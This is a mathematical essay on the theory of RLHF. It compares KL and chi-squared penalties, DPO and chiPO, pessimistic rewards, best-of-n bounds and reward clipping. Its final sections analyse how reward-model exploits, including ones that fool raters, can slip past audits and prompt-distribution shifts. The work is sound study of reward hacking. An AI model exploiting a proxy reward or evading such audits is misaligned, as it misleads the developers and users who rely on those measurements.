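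The KL penalty is not enough because it allows very large probability ratios, of order exp(R/β) when rewards span a range R. Suppose a developer has a million comparisons, and a worthless response has a base probability of 10^−7, so raters have probably never seen it. Suppose also that the reward model wrongly assigns it a reward of 1. To be sure that the response's probability under the tilted policy stays below 1 per cent, the developer must set β to at least 0.087.

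But with a β that large, the policy will sometimes give the worse of two responses even when there is enough data to tell which is better. If two common responses are equally likely under the base policy and their rewards differ by 0.11, the policy still gives the worse one about 22 per cent of the time, so its average true reward is about 0.024 lower than if it always gave the better one.

With the chi-squared penalty (β/2)·χ², no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β. At β = 0.001, the unseen response has a probability of at most 0.0001, and the policy always chooses the better of the two common responses. It loses at most 0.00025, whatever the gap between those two.

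As the number of comparisons n grows, the KL penalty needs a β of order 1/log n to suppress responses with base probabilities around 1/n, while the chi-squared penalty can use a β of order 1/√n. In an example constructed by Huang and colleagues, the regret of DPO falls only like 1/log n even with the best β, while the regret of their own method falls like 1/√n. Increasing n from a million to a trillion only halves 1/log n.

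Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. DPO treats β·log(π/π0) as the reward implied by a policy and fits it to the comparisons. χPO uses β·[π/π0 + log(π/π0)], which corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL together, and clips differences between these implied rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss of true reward against any policy π* is at most of order

B·√(C·log(M/δ)/n) + β·C + B²·log(M/δ)/(βn), with B = V_max·exp(2R).

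Here C is the coverage of π*, M is the number of candidate policies, R ≥ 1 bounds the true reward, and V_max bounds the differences between implied rewards. One of the candidates must be the exact optimum of the penalised true objective. This bound applies to true reward without a penalty, unlike the bound in ε and β above. The best β balances the last two terms, and the resulting loss is of the same order as the first term.

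The constants are large. With R = 1, V_max = 2, C = 10, 24 million candidate policies, 95 per cent confidence and the unstated constant set to 1, bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes 4.4 million comparisons. With R = 5 and V_max = 10 instead, bringing it down to 0.5, the same share of the range, takes about 4 × 10^13. The exponential arises because large differences in reward are hard to measure from comparisons. Raters following the Bradley–Terry model choose the better of two responses 99.995 per cent of the time if the rewards differ by 10 units and 99.988 per cent of the time if they differ by 9, so telling these cases apart takes a great many ratings.

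The best β also depends on C. A developer who doesn't know C can set β from the other quantities alone, but the loss then grows with C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues show that, for policies built from a class of reward models, a single value of β works for all comparison policies, though they say it is unclear how to find it from data.

They tested χPO against DPO on a summarisation task, with three random seeds.

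| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the noise. χPO does better when β is badly chosen or training runs too long. The comparison somewhat favours χPO because, at the same β, it applies a chi-squared penalty on top of the full KL penalty.

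### Pessimism

The chi-squared penalty is an indirect form of pessimism, the principle of preferring a response only as far as the data support it. A direct form subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse such a method for a problem with S prompts and A possible responses. Raters score responses directly, on a scale where the true reward lies between 0 and 1. If a response to a given prompt has N ratings, the method takes their average and subtracts

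b = √(4·log(2SA/δ)/N).

It then computes the tilted policy for the reduced rewards. With high probability, every reduced reward U lies between V − 2b and V, so the error X is never positive. This changes both earlier bounds.

- The linear bound was E_{π_U}[X] − E_{π_V}[X]. Its first term is now at most zero, so the loss is at most the average of 2b under π_V.
- In the quadratic bound, the variance of X is at most the average of X². Tilting by X now favours responses whose error is close to zero, so this average is highest under π_V itself. The loss is at most E_{π_V}[X²]/(2β).

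Both averages are over responses from the ideal policy π_V, so the reward of a response that π_V does not produce can be very uncertain without affecting the guarantee.

With a single prompt and n ratings, a response y receives about n·π0(y) of them. Let C_max be the largest ratio π_V/π0. Substituting for b shows that the loss is at most about 8·log(2A/δ)·A·C_max/(βn) and also 4·√(log(2A/δ)·A·C_max/n). Ji and colleagues prove bounds of these orders for S prompts, allowing for fluctuations in the number of ratings.

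Language models have too many responses to rate each one, so in practice the uncertainty has to come from the reward model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, let the reward r of each response have a probability distribution and replace it with

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)].

This is the value an adversary would reach by changing the distribution to minimise the average reward plus a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence from the original. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals μ − σ²/(2β). For an ensemble of reward models, it approaches the mean score when β is large and the lowest score when β is small, and both of these limits are common rules for combining an ensemble's scores.

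At σ = β = 0.1 the deduction is 0.05, or half a standard deviation, and the true reward would fall below the reduced reward about 31 per cent of the time. The reduced reward is therefore not a high-confidence lower limit, and the guarantee for b does not carry over. Hahami and colleagues stress that σ must track the real uncertainty, and that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71 per cent.

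If the distribution is right, using the mean μ as the reward maximises the expected value of J_V, because J_V is linear in the reward. Pessimism is useful when the distribution may be wrong, but the deduction is calculated from that same distribution. If several reward models have learned the same preference for long answers, they will give those answers similar scores, so σ will be small and there will be almost no deduction.

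### How many ratings, and at which β

The first sharp analysis of this kind came from Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. (A contextual bandit is a problem with one prompt, one response and one reward at a time.) To come within γ of the best penalised objective, their method needs on the order of

max{D²/β², 1/(βγ)}·log N_R

ratings, where N_R measures the size of the class of candidate reward functions. D² measures coverage. It is the largest squared difference between two candidates on any one response, divided by their mean squared difference under the base policy. Zhao and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least on the order of min{1/(βγ), 1/γ²}·log N_R ratings in the worst case. The penalty can therefore reduce the number of ratings by a factor of at most about β/γ, and it gives no saving until γ is below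 β.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers online learning with a single prompt. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses a response, sees a noisy rating and updates its policy. The algorithm adds its uncertainty allowance to each estimated reward instead of subtracting it, so it tries uncertain responses and gets coverage from the data it collects. The table gives the loss per response in both 2026 papers, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors.

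| Data | Larger β | Smaller β | Boundary | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of n ratings (Ji and colleagues, offline) | S·A·C_max/(βn) | √(S·A·C_max/n) | β = √(S·A·C_max/n) | C_max |
| T rounds of online ratings (Ji and colleagues, online) | A·log²T/(βT) | √(A·log T/T) | β = √(A/T) | none |

Lower bounds match every entry up to logarithms. For a fixed set of ratings and a large β, the proof gives about half the responses a reward of either ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ, with Δ of order √(A/n). Each response has only about n/A ratings, too few to tell which of the two rewards it has. The strong penalty makes the ideal policy give every response some probability, so each wrong guess adds a loss of order Δ²/(βA). Summing these losses over the responses gives A/(βn).

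For a fixed set of ratings, the fast rate begins only when the guaranteed loss has already fallen to β. With S = 100, A = 10 and C_max = 5, this takes 500,000 ratings at β = 0.1 and 50 million at β = 0.01. C_max can also grow as β falls, up to exp(1/β), so the dependence on β can be worse than the table shows. Ji and colleagues list an earlier analysis that doesn't use pessimism and has an extra factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

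The fast rate is of little help to a developer who wants true reward. Matching a policy π* that is k nats from the base adds β·k to the loss of true reward, as shown above. Once the fast rate begins, the penalised loss is below β, so for any k above 1 the β·k term is the larger part of the bound, and more data do not reduce it. Lowering β does, but then the fast rate takes more data to reach. Ji and colleagues warn that logarithmic regret on the penalised objective need not mean optimal regret on the reward. They also note that in earlier analyses, KL-penalised algorithms judged by reward alone still need on the order of 1/γ² samples.

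The same restriction applies when the reward is learned from demonstrations. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a fast rate in both the number of expert demonstrations and the number of practice episodes. The result is for a penalised measure of imitation and fixed penalty strengths.

### When no reward model in the class is right

The upper bounds so far assume that the true reward is among the candidates. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the candidate that makes this largest error smallest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average penalised loss over T rounds is at most of order

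(1/β)·[d·log(N_R·T/δ)/T + ζ²].

d limits how often new observations can still differ substantially from the predictions of a learner that fits rewards from this class. The first term vanishes as T grows, but ζ²/β remains. With ζ = β = 0.1, it is 0.1 in every round.

This floor has the same form as ε²/(2β) and is also loose when β is small. At β = 0.01 it is 1, the whole range of the reward, while a reward model with errors of at most 0.1 can't cause a loss of more than 0.2. The algorithm's optimism suggests a tighter bound. Its estimated rewards are at least as high as the true ones, so the loss in a round is at most the average overestimate, which leaves a floor of order ζ once the data are plentiful. The growth of the stated bound as β goes to 0 therefore comes from the quadratic argument, not from the learning problem.

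ζ is also a demanding measure, since a single badly misjudged response can make it large even if the base policy almost never gives that response. For tasks of H steps the floor becomes H³ζ²/β in total, which for H = 10 is a thousand times larger. The algorithm needs to know ζ, or to search over possible values at some extra cost. It also receives a noisy rating of the true reward after every response, whereas most RLHF runs optimise a reward model that stays fixed. Hong and colleagues leave heavy-tailed reward errors to future work.

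### A bound for the whole pipeline

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, address a fixed reward model and a detail of real implementations. Training code estimates the KL from the log-ratio log(π/π0) of sampled responses, and often clips this log-ratio to lie between −τ and τ so that a few extreme values do not dominate. They compare the objective measured on n prompts with m responses each, using the learned reward and clipped log-ratios, with the true objective J_V. The gap is at most the sum of three terms:

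- sampling error, (1 + 2βτ)·[√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nm))];
- reward shift, √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution;
- clipping error, β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log-ratio.

The sampling error follows from a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the clipped penalty between −βτ and βτ, so each response contributes a number within a range of 1 + 2βτ. With β = 0.1, τ = 10, 10,000 prompts, 4 responses each and 95 per cent confidence, the term is

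3 × (0.0148 + 0.0074) ≈ 0.067.

Spreading the same 40,000 responses over 40,000 different prompts would reduce it to 0.044. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend one response per prompt, unless a new prompt takes much more resources to process than another response.

The figure of 0.067 holds for a policy fixed before anyone draws the evaluation prompts. Tang and colleagues note that developers often choose the policy after seeing data, and they prove a second theorem for that case. In this theorem, Q is a distribution over policies that represents the developer's choice, and P is a distribution over policies chosen without the evaluation data. In the sampling term, KL(Q‖P) + log(8/δ) replaces log(4/δ). If a developer uses the evaluation prompts to pick the best of 100 existing checkpoints, KL(Q‖P) is log 100 and the sampling term rises to 0.099.

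Training on the evaluation prompts can make the sampling term much larger. The term exceeds 1, the full range of the reward, once KL(Q‖P) reaches about 980 nats, which is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ nats per parameter for a network with 3 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues give a formula for KL(Q‖P) under stochastic gradient descent, but it assumes that training ends near a stable optimum where the weights fluctuate like a normal distribution, and it applies to a policy drawn at random from that distribution. Evaluating on fresh prompts is simpler. If neither the policy nor the reward model depends on the evaluation prompts, the first theorem applies and the sampling term is 0.067 again.

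The two remaining terms can be much larger. The average absolute log-ratio is at least the KL, so clipping at τ removes at least KL − τ on average. If a policy's KL from the base policy is 20 nats, clipping at τ = 10 makes the clipping error at least 1. Raising τ to 50 would allow for such a policy but increase the sampling error to 0.24.

For the previous section's examples with normal distributions, √(1 + χ²) equals exp(KL) if the reward model's training data came from the base policy and the prompts have not changed. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 then gives a reward-shift term of 0.27 at 1 nat and about 2,200 at 10 nats. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't observe this error directly from pairwise preferences.

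## How can one tell whether a finite bound is informative?

An explicit bound can be uninformative because it is looser than what one would know without it, or because it depends on a constant that nobody can determine. For example, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, an estimate of mean reward within that range can't be wrong by more than 1. Tang and colleagues' reward-shift term came to about 2,200 at a distance of 10 nats, so it is vacuous there. When a bound is uninformative for either reason, a developer can still sample the trained policy and measure its performance.

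### One result in two versions

The closeness of best-of-n to the tilted policy has a limit theorem, a finite inequality and exact answers in simple cases, so one can check each against the others. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, wanted to explain why best-of-n often matches more elaborate training on the trade-off between reward and KL. In their model a response has m independent tokens with the same distribution, and its reward is the sum of the token rewards. The tilted policy has a KL budget of δ nats per token, or Δ = mδ in total, and best-of-n draws n = e^Δ responses. They prove that

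KL(best-of-n‖tilted)/m goes to 0 as m grows.

The proof has three steps.

1. The KL of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n = Δ, so both policies respect the same budget.
2. If a policy within the budget has a mean proxy reward ε below that of the tilted policy, its KL from the tilted policy is at most ε/β.
3. In long responses, best-of-n almost always returns a text whose token frequencies are close to those of the tilted policy. The shortfall per token, ε/m, therefore goes to 0.

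*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the theorem to Markov chains, where the next token depends on a context of fixed length. This is more realistic than independent tokens, but the chain must be able to return to every context, and the reward must still be a sum of local terms, each depending on two adjacent contexts. A language model that conditions on the whole text so far does not meet the first condition, because its context never repeats within a response. A reward for a correct final answer does not meet the second, because it is not a sum of local terms.

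The number of draws required is also large. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response needs n = e^20, or about 500 million draws.

### What dividing by length hides

Any total that grows more slowly than m disappears when divided by m. Suppose the proxy reward is uniform between 0 and 1. For large n, the winning score of best-of-n falls short of 1 by an amount that is approximately exponential with rate n. Under the tilted policy the shortfall is approximately exponential with rate 1/β, and the KL from the base policy is log(1/β) − 1. Setting this equal to log n gives a rate of e·n, so the KL between the two policies tends to

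log(n/(e·n)) + e·n/n − 1 = e − 2 ≈ 0.72.

Harris and colleagues' formula implies that a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate could tell the two policies apart after about four responses. Much smaller gaps between policies can matter too. In the crashing-program example, best-of-4 is only 0.055 nats from the tilted policy at β = 0.5, yet their mean true rewards differ by 0.12.

The gap of 0.72 nats comes from matching the two policies by setting n = e^Δ. With a uniform reward, the KL of best-of-n from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, about 1 nat below the budget Δ. If the tilted policy gets this smaller budget, its rate becomes n and the gap goes to 0.

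For long responses with independent tokens, the gap grows with length under either matching. The winning scores of best-of-n fall within a range of roughly fixed width, while the tilted policy's scores spread over a range that grows like √m. The tilted policy therefore assigns probability of order 1/√m to the range where best-of-n nearly always lands, and the total KL grows like ½·log m. The table gives the values for normally distributed token rewards and a budget of 0.1 nats per token.

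| Tokens | Budget Δ (nats) | KL between the policies | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.0003 |

The last column agrees with the theorem, although the policies become easier to tell apart as responses get longer. In their summary of results, Yang and colleagues nonetheless describe the KL itself as vanishingly small, which is more than they prove.

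Balasundaram and Rameshwar also ask when the two policies are exactly equal for a response of length one. Let u be the share of base responses with a lower proxy reward than a given response. If no two responses tie, best-of-n multiplies the response's probability by n·u^(n−1), while tilting multiplies it by exp(U/β)/Z. The two factors agree for every response only if

U = b + β·(n − 1)·log u

for some constant b. The reward then has a ceiling b, and its shortfall below that ceiling is exponential with mean β·(n − 1). A reward with this distribution gives exact equality for every n, as long as β shrinks in proportion to 1/(n − 1).

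Real vocabularies are discrete, so the paper also considers d equally likely responses with the corresponding rewards. For n ≥ 4, the KL is then n/(8(n − 2)d²) plus terms of order 1/d³. With n = 10 and d = 100, the leading term is 0.000016 nats.

This may explain a simulation result that surprised Yang and colleagues. They used random distributions p for the base policy and q for the reward, with U = log q. For every n up to 1,000, the undivided KL stayed below 0.01 nats when there were more than 1,000 possible responses, and below 0.5 nats when there were fewer than 10. If they generated q by drawing uniform numbers and rescaling them to add up to 1, log q has almost exactly the distribution that makes the policies equal. The KL could be larger for other rewards.

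### A finite bound that grows with n

The finite inequality mentioned in the first section is Proposition 2 in the June 2024 version of Mroueh's paper. For a proxy reward between −M and M and n = e^Δ, it is

KL(best-of-n‖tilted) ≤ √(2π)·(M/β)·(e^(M/β) − e^(−M/β)) / (Z·√n).

More draws do not necessarily shrink the bound, even though √n is in the denominator, because n and β are linked. A larger KL budget requires a smaller β.

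A much simpler bound is available for comparison. The proof of Proposition 2 begins by showing that the KL between the two policies is at most the difference in their mean proxy rewards, divided by β. Two means between −M and M differ by at most 2M, so the KL is at most 2M/β. Proposition 2 is always weaker than this:

1. For the tilted policy, log Z equals its mean proxy reward divided by β, minus Δ. Hence Z is at most e^(M/β)/n.
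2. Substituting this value shows that the right-hand side of Proposition 2 is at least √(2π)·(M/β)·(1 − e^(−2M/β))·√n.
3. The variance of a reward between −M and M is at most M², so Δ is at most (M/β)²/2. For n ≥ 2 this makes M/β at least 1.17 and the bracket at least 0.9.
4. Proposition 2 is therefore at least 1.1·√n times as large as 2M/β.

One can also express the problem in terms of Δ alone. The log-ratio under the tilted policy never exceeds 2M/β, so neither does Δ. By Step 2, the bound in Proposition 2 is then at least √(2π)·Δ·sinh(Δ/2), which is over 1,800 nats at Δ = 10. For a uniform reward, the bound is far larger.

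| n | Actual KL | Simple bound, 2M/β | Proposition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 27 | 293 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 272 | 9,260 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 2,718 | 293,000 |

The weakness comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, to the average of exp(U/β) over n draws. That average depends mostly on rare high-scoring responses, and e^Δ draws are barely enough to include them. Replacing the range of exp(U/β) with its exact standard deviation would change the bound to (M/β)·√(χ²/n), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the tilted policy from the base. Since 1 + χ² is at least e^Δ = n, this is at least (M/β)·√(1 − 1/n), so the bound would still not vanish.

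The calculation above concerns the 2024 inequality, but ML Anthology lists a later version of the paper, by Mroueh and Apoorva Nitsure, in TMLR for 2025. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites the later version and Yang and colleagues for the claim that, with bounded rewards and some regularity, best-of-n is "asymptotically close" to the optimum under a KL budget. The 2024 inequality cannot support that claim for n = e^Δ, and Yang and colleagues' theorem supports it only per token and for additive rewards.

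A valid bound can also be uninformative outside the cases where it is tight. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, as Mroueh does, that the KL of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For a pass/fail score with a base pass rate of one half, best-of-n can at most double the probability of a pass, so its KL is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula exceeds that limit from n = 5 onwards.

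### Constants that no sample can bound

A bound may give a small number only after someone supplies a constant. The KL certificate for true reward, for example, subtracts σ_X·√(2·KL) from the proxy gain, where σ_X is the sub-Gaussian constant of the error. A developer cannot reliably estimate σ_X by labelling a sample of base responses without already knowing something about the tails of the error. In *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956), R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that without some restriction on the tails, no finite sample gives a useful confidence limit even on a mean.

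Suppose a method takes N samples and returns an upper limit on the mean that is correct at least 95 per cent of the time for every distribution with a finite mean.

1. Take any distribution F with mean μ. Let G be a second distribution that draws from F with probability 1 − ε and otherwise returns the value c/ε. The mean of G is (1 − ε)·μ + c.
2. With probability (1 − ε)^N, a sample from G contains no extreme value and looks exactly like a sample from F. For small enough ε this probability is as close to 1 as one likes.
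3. The limit must be correct for G too. On samples from F it must therefore be at least about μ + c nearly 95 per cent of the time.
4. Since c can be any number, the upper limit on samples from F must be infinite at least 95 per cent of the time.

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and c = 10, the extreme value is 10 million. This value raises the mean by 10, but a sample of 10,000 misses it 99 times in 100.

If F is bounded, so is every G in this argument. Assuming that the error is bounded or light-tailed therefore doesn't help unless the assumption comes with a number. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues' Hill estimates describe the tail of a reward only over the range of scores they sampled.

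σ_X is at least as hard to bound as the mean, because a single very rare error can make it large, as in the exploit example.

The restriction can be one-sided. To guarantee that the mean true reward is not too low, a developer needs to know how bad a response can be, but not how good, because any rare, very good responses that the sample misses would only make the true mean higher than the estimate.

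A developer must therefore assume a value of σ_X or use rewards that are bounded by design. Bounded rewards provide a known constant, but it can be too large to be useful. If U and V both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so σ_X is at most 1. Similarly, the sub-Gaussian constant of U is at most ½, so no policy can have a proxy gain above ½·√(2·KL). With σ_X set to 1, the certificate subtracts √(2·KL) from the proxy gain, and the result is negative for every policy other than the base policy. The certificate therefore cannot guarantee an improvement without evidence that errors are typically much smaller than the range allows.

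Samples from the base policy can provide some of that evidence, but its strength depends on how far the trained policy is from the base policy. Suppose that 30,000 labelled base responses contain no error above some chosen size. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, the base policy produces such errors with probability at most one in 10,000. A trained policy that makes no response more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy will produce them at most 1 per cent of the time. A KL limit of 10 nats does not rule out a trained policy that always produces them, because raising an event's probability from one in 10,000 to one takes only 9.2 nats.

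### What clipping costs

Developers can bound a reward by clipping it, which replaces values above a ceiling with the ceiling and values below a floor with the floor. This is harmless when values beyond these limits are mostly measurement error, or when the developer doesn't care how far past the limits they go. Otherwise the guarantee applies to a different quantity from the one the developer wants.

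Clipping high proxy rewards limits improvement in the true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward, which is standard normal under the base policy, and a developer clips the proxy at 2. All responses with a true reward above 2 then get the same proxy reward. As β goes to 0, the tilted policy tends to the base policy restricted to those responses, and its mean true reward tends to 2.37. Without clipping, a tilted policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base policy would have a mean true reward of 4.47.

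Clipping very low rewards can make a dangerous policy look good. Suppose one policy always earns a true reward of 0. A second earns 0.5 in 999 responses out of 1,000 and causes a disaster with a reward of −1,000 in the remaining one. The second policy's mean reward is about −0.5. Clipping rewards at a floor of −1 raises that mean to about 0.5, so training on the clipped reward would choose the second policy.

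The mean true reward equals the mean clipped reward, minus the average amount by which values fall below the floor, plus the average amount by which they exceed the ceiling. Bounding the average shortfall below the floor requires information about the lower tail. Clipping therefore replaces the unknown σ_X in the inequality with a known constant, but it introduces an unknown bias if the extremes matter.

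### Auditing the trained policy

Much of the difficulty so far comes from predicting how one policy will behave from data about another. Once training has finished, a developer can sample the trained policy's own outputs and label them. If true reward lies between 0 and 1 and each of N outputs answers a fresh, independently drawn prompt, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample mean overstates the real mean by t or more to

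exp(−2Nt²).

For a margin of t = 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, N is log(20)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 600 outputs. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 raises N to about 15,000. The calculation doesn't involve β, the KL, coverage, the number of parameters or the tail of the proxy reward. Huang and colleagues' bound, which required millions of comparisons, is for learning a good policy from data, whereas an audit only measures an existing policy.

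Choosing the policy after seeing the labels weakens the guarantee, as it does with Tang and colleagues' sampling term. Auditing 100 checkpoints and keeping the best one takes about 1,520 outputs per checkpoint for the same margin and confidence.

An accurate mean can also conceal rare failures. A policy that exploits the reward model once in 1,000 outputs gets through 600 samples without a single exploit 55 per cent of the time. To rule out a rate p with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs about 3/p samples with no exploit among them, since

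(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05 when N is about log(20)/p.

Ruling out an exploit rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean samples, meaning samples without an exploit. If one of the 3,000 contains an exploit, the data are still compatible with a rate of up to about one in 630. A service that gives 10 million answers a day would need 3 million clean samples to rule out an average of more than 10 exploits a day.

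The severity of exploits matters as much as their frequency. If each exploit lowers the true reward by D units, keeping the expected loss below ε requires about 3D/ε clean samples. For example, if D is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, the developer needs about 30,000 clean samples. The developer must also know an upper bound on D, which is the same one-sided restriction on the tail as before.

Labelling is usually the most expensive step, and the proxy can help to decide which outputs to label. Suppose that exploits make up one output in 1,000 and that all of them score in the top 1 per cent of the trained policy's outputs. Exploits then make up one in ten of that group. A developer could score 100,000 outputs automatically and label 30 random ones from the top 1,000, with only about a 4 per cent chance of missing every exploit. This saves labels only if exploits do score that high, and the search would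 miss any exploit that scores no higher than a good answer.

An audit's result applies only to the distribution of prompts it sampled. Suppose one type of prompt always makes the policy exploit the proxy, and this type makes up one prompt in 10,000 during the audit but one in ten after release. An audit of 600 prompts has a 94 per cent chance of containing none of them, yet the released policy would exploit the proxy in a tenth of its answers. Users can cause this shift deliberately by searching for such prompts. For a reward between 0 and 1, a change of prompts can lower the mean by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, but a developer can rarely know that distance in advance.

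Faulty labels are harder to deal with. If raters recognise only half of the exploits, the developer needs 6,000 apparently clean samples instead of 3,000 to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. If an exploit works by convincing raters, as the confident wrong diagnosis of the crashing program might, they may never recognise it, in which case more samples won't help. Similarly, if raters overrate answers by 0.1 on average, the estimate of the mean will be too high by 0.1 however many answers they label.

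When further training changes the policy, the transportation inequality is useful again, with the audited policy in place of the base policy. A true reward between 0 and 1 has a sub-Gaussian constant of at most ½, so an update of k nats lowers its mean by at most √(k/2).

| Further training (nats) | Largest possible fall in mean true reward |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 |

An update of 0.005 nats can therefore use up all the margin left by the original 600 samples, and after 2 nats the inequality is vacuous. The rate of a rare failure can grow faster in proportion. An update of 0.1 nats can raise an exploit's rate from 0.1 per cent to nearly 4 per cent, so even modest further training requires a new audit.
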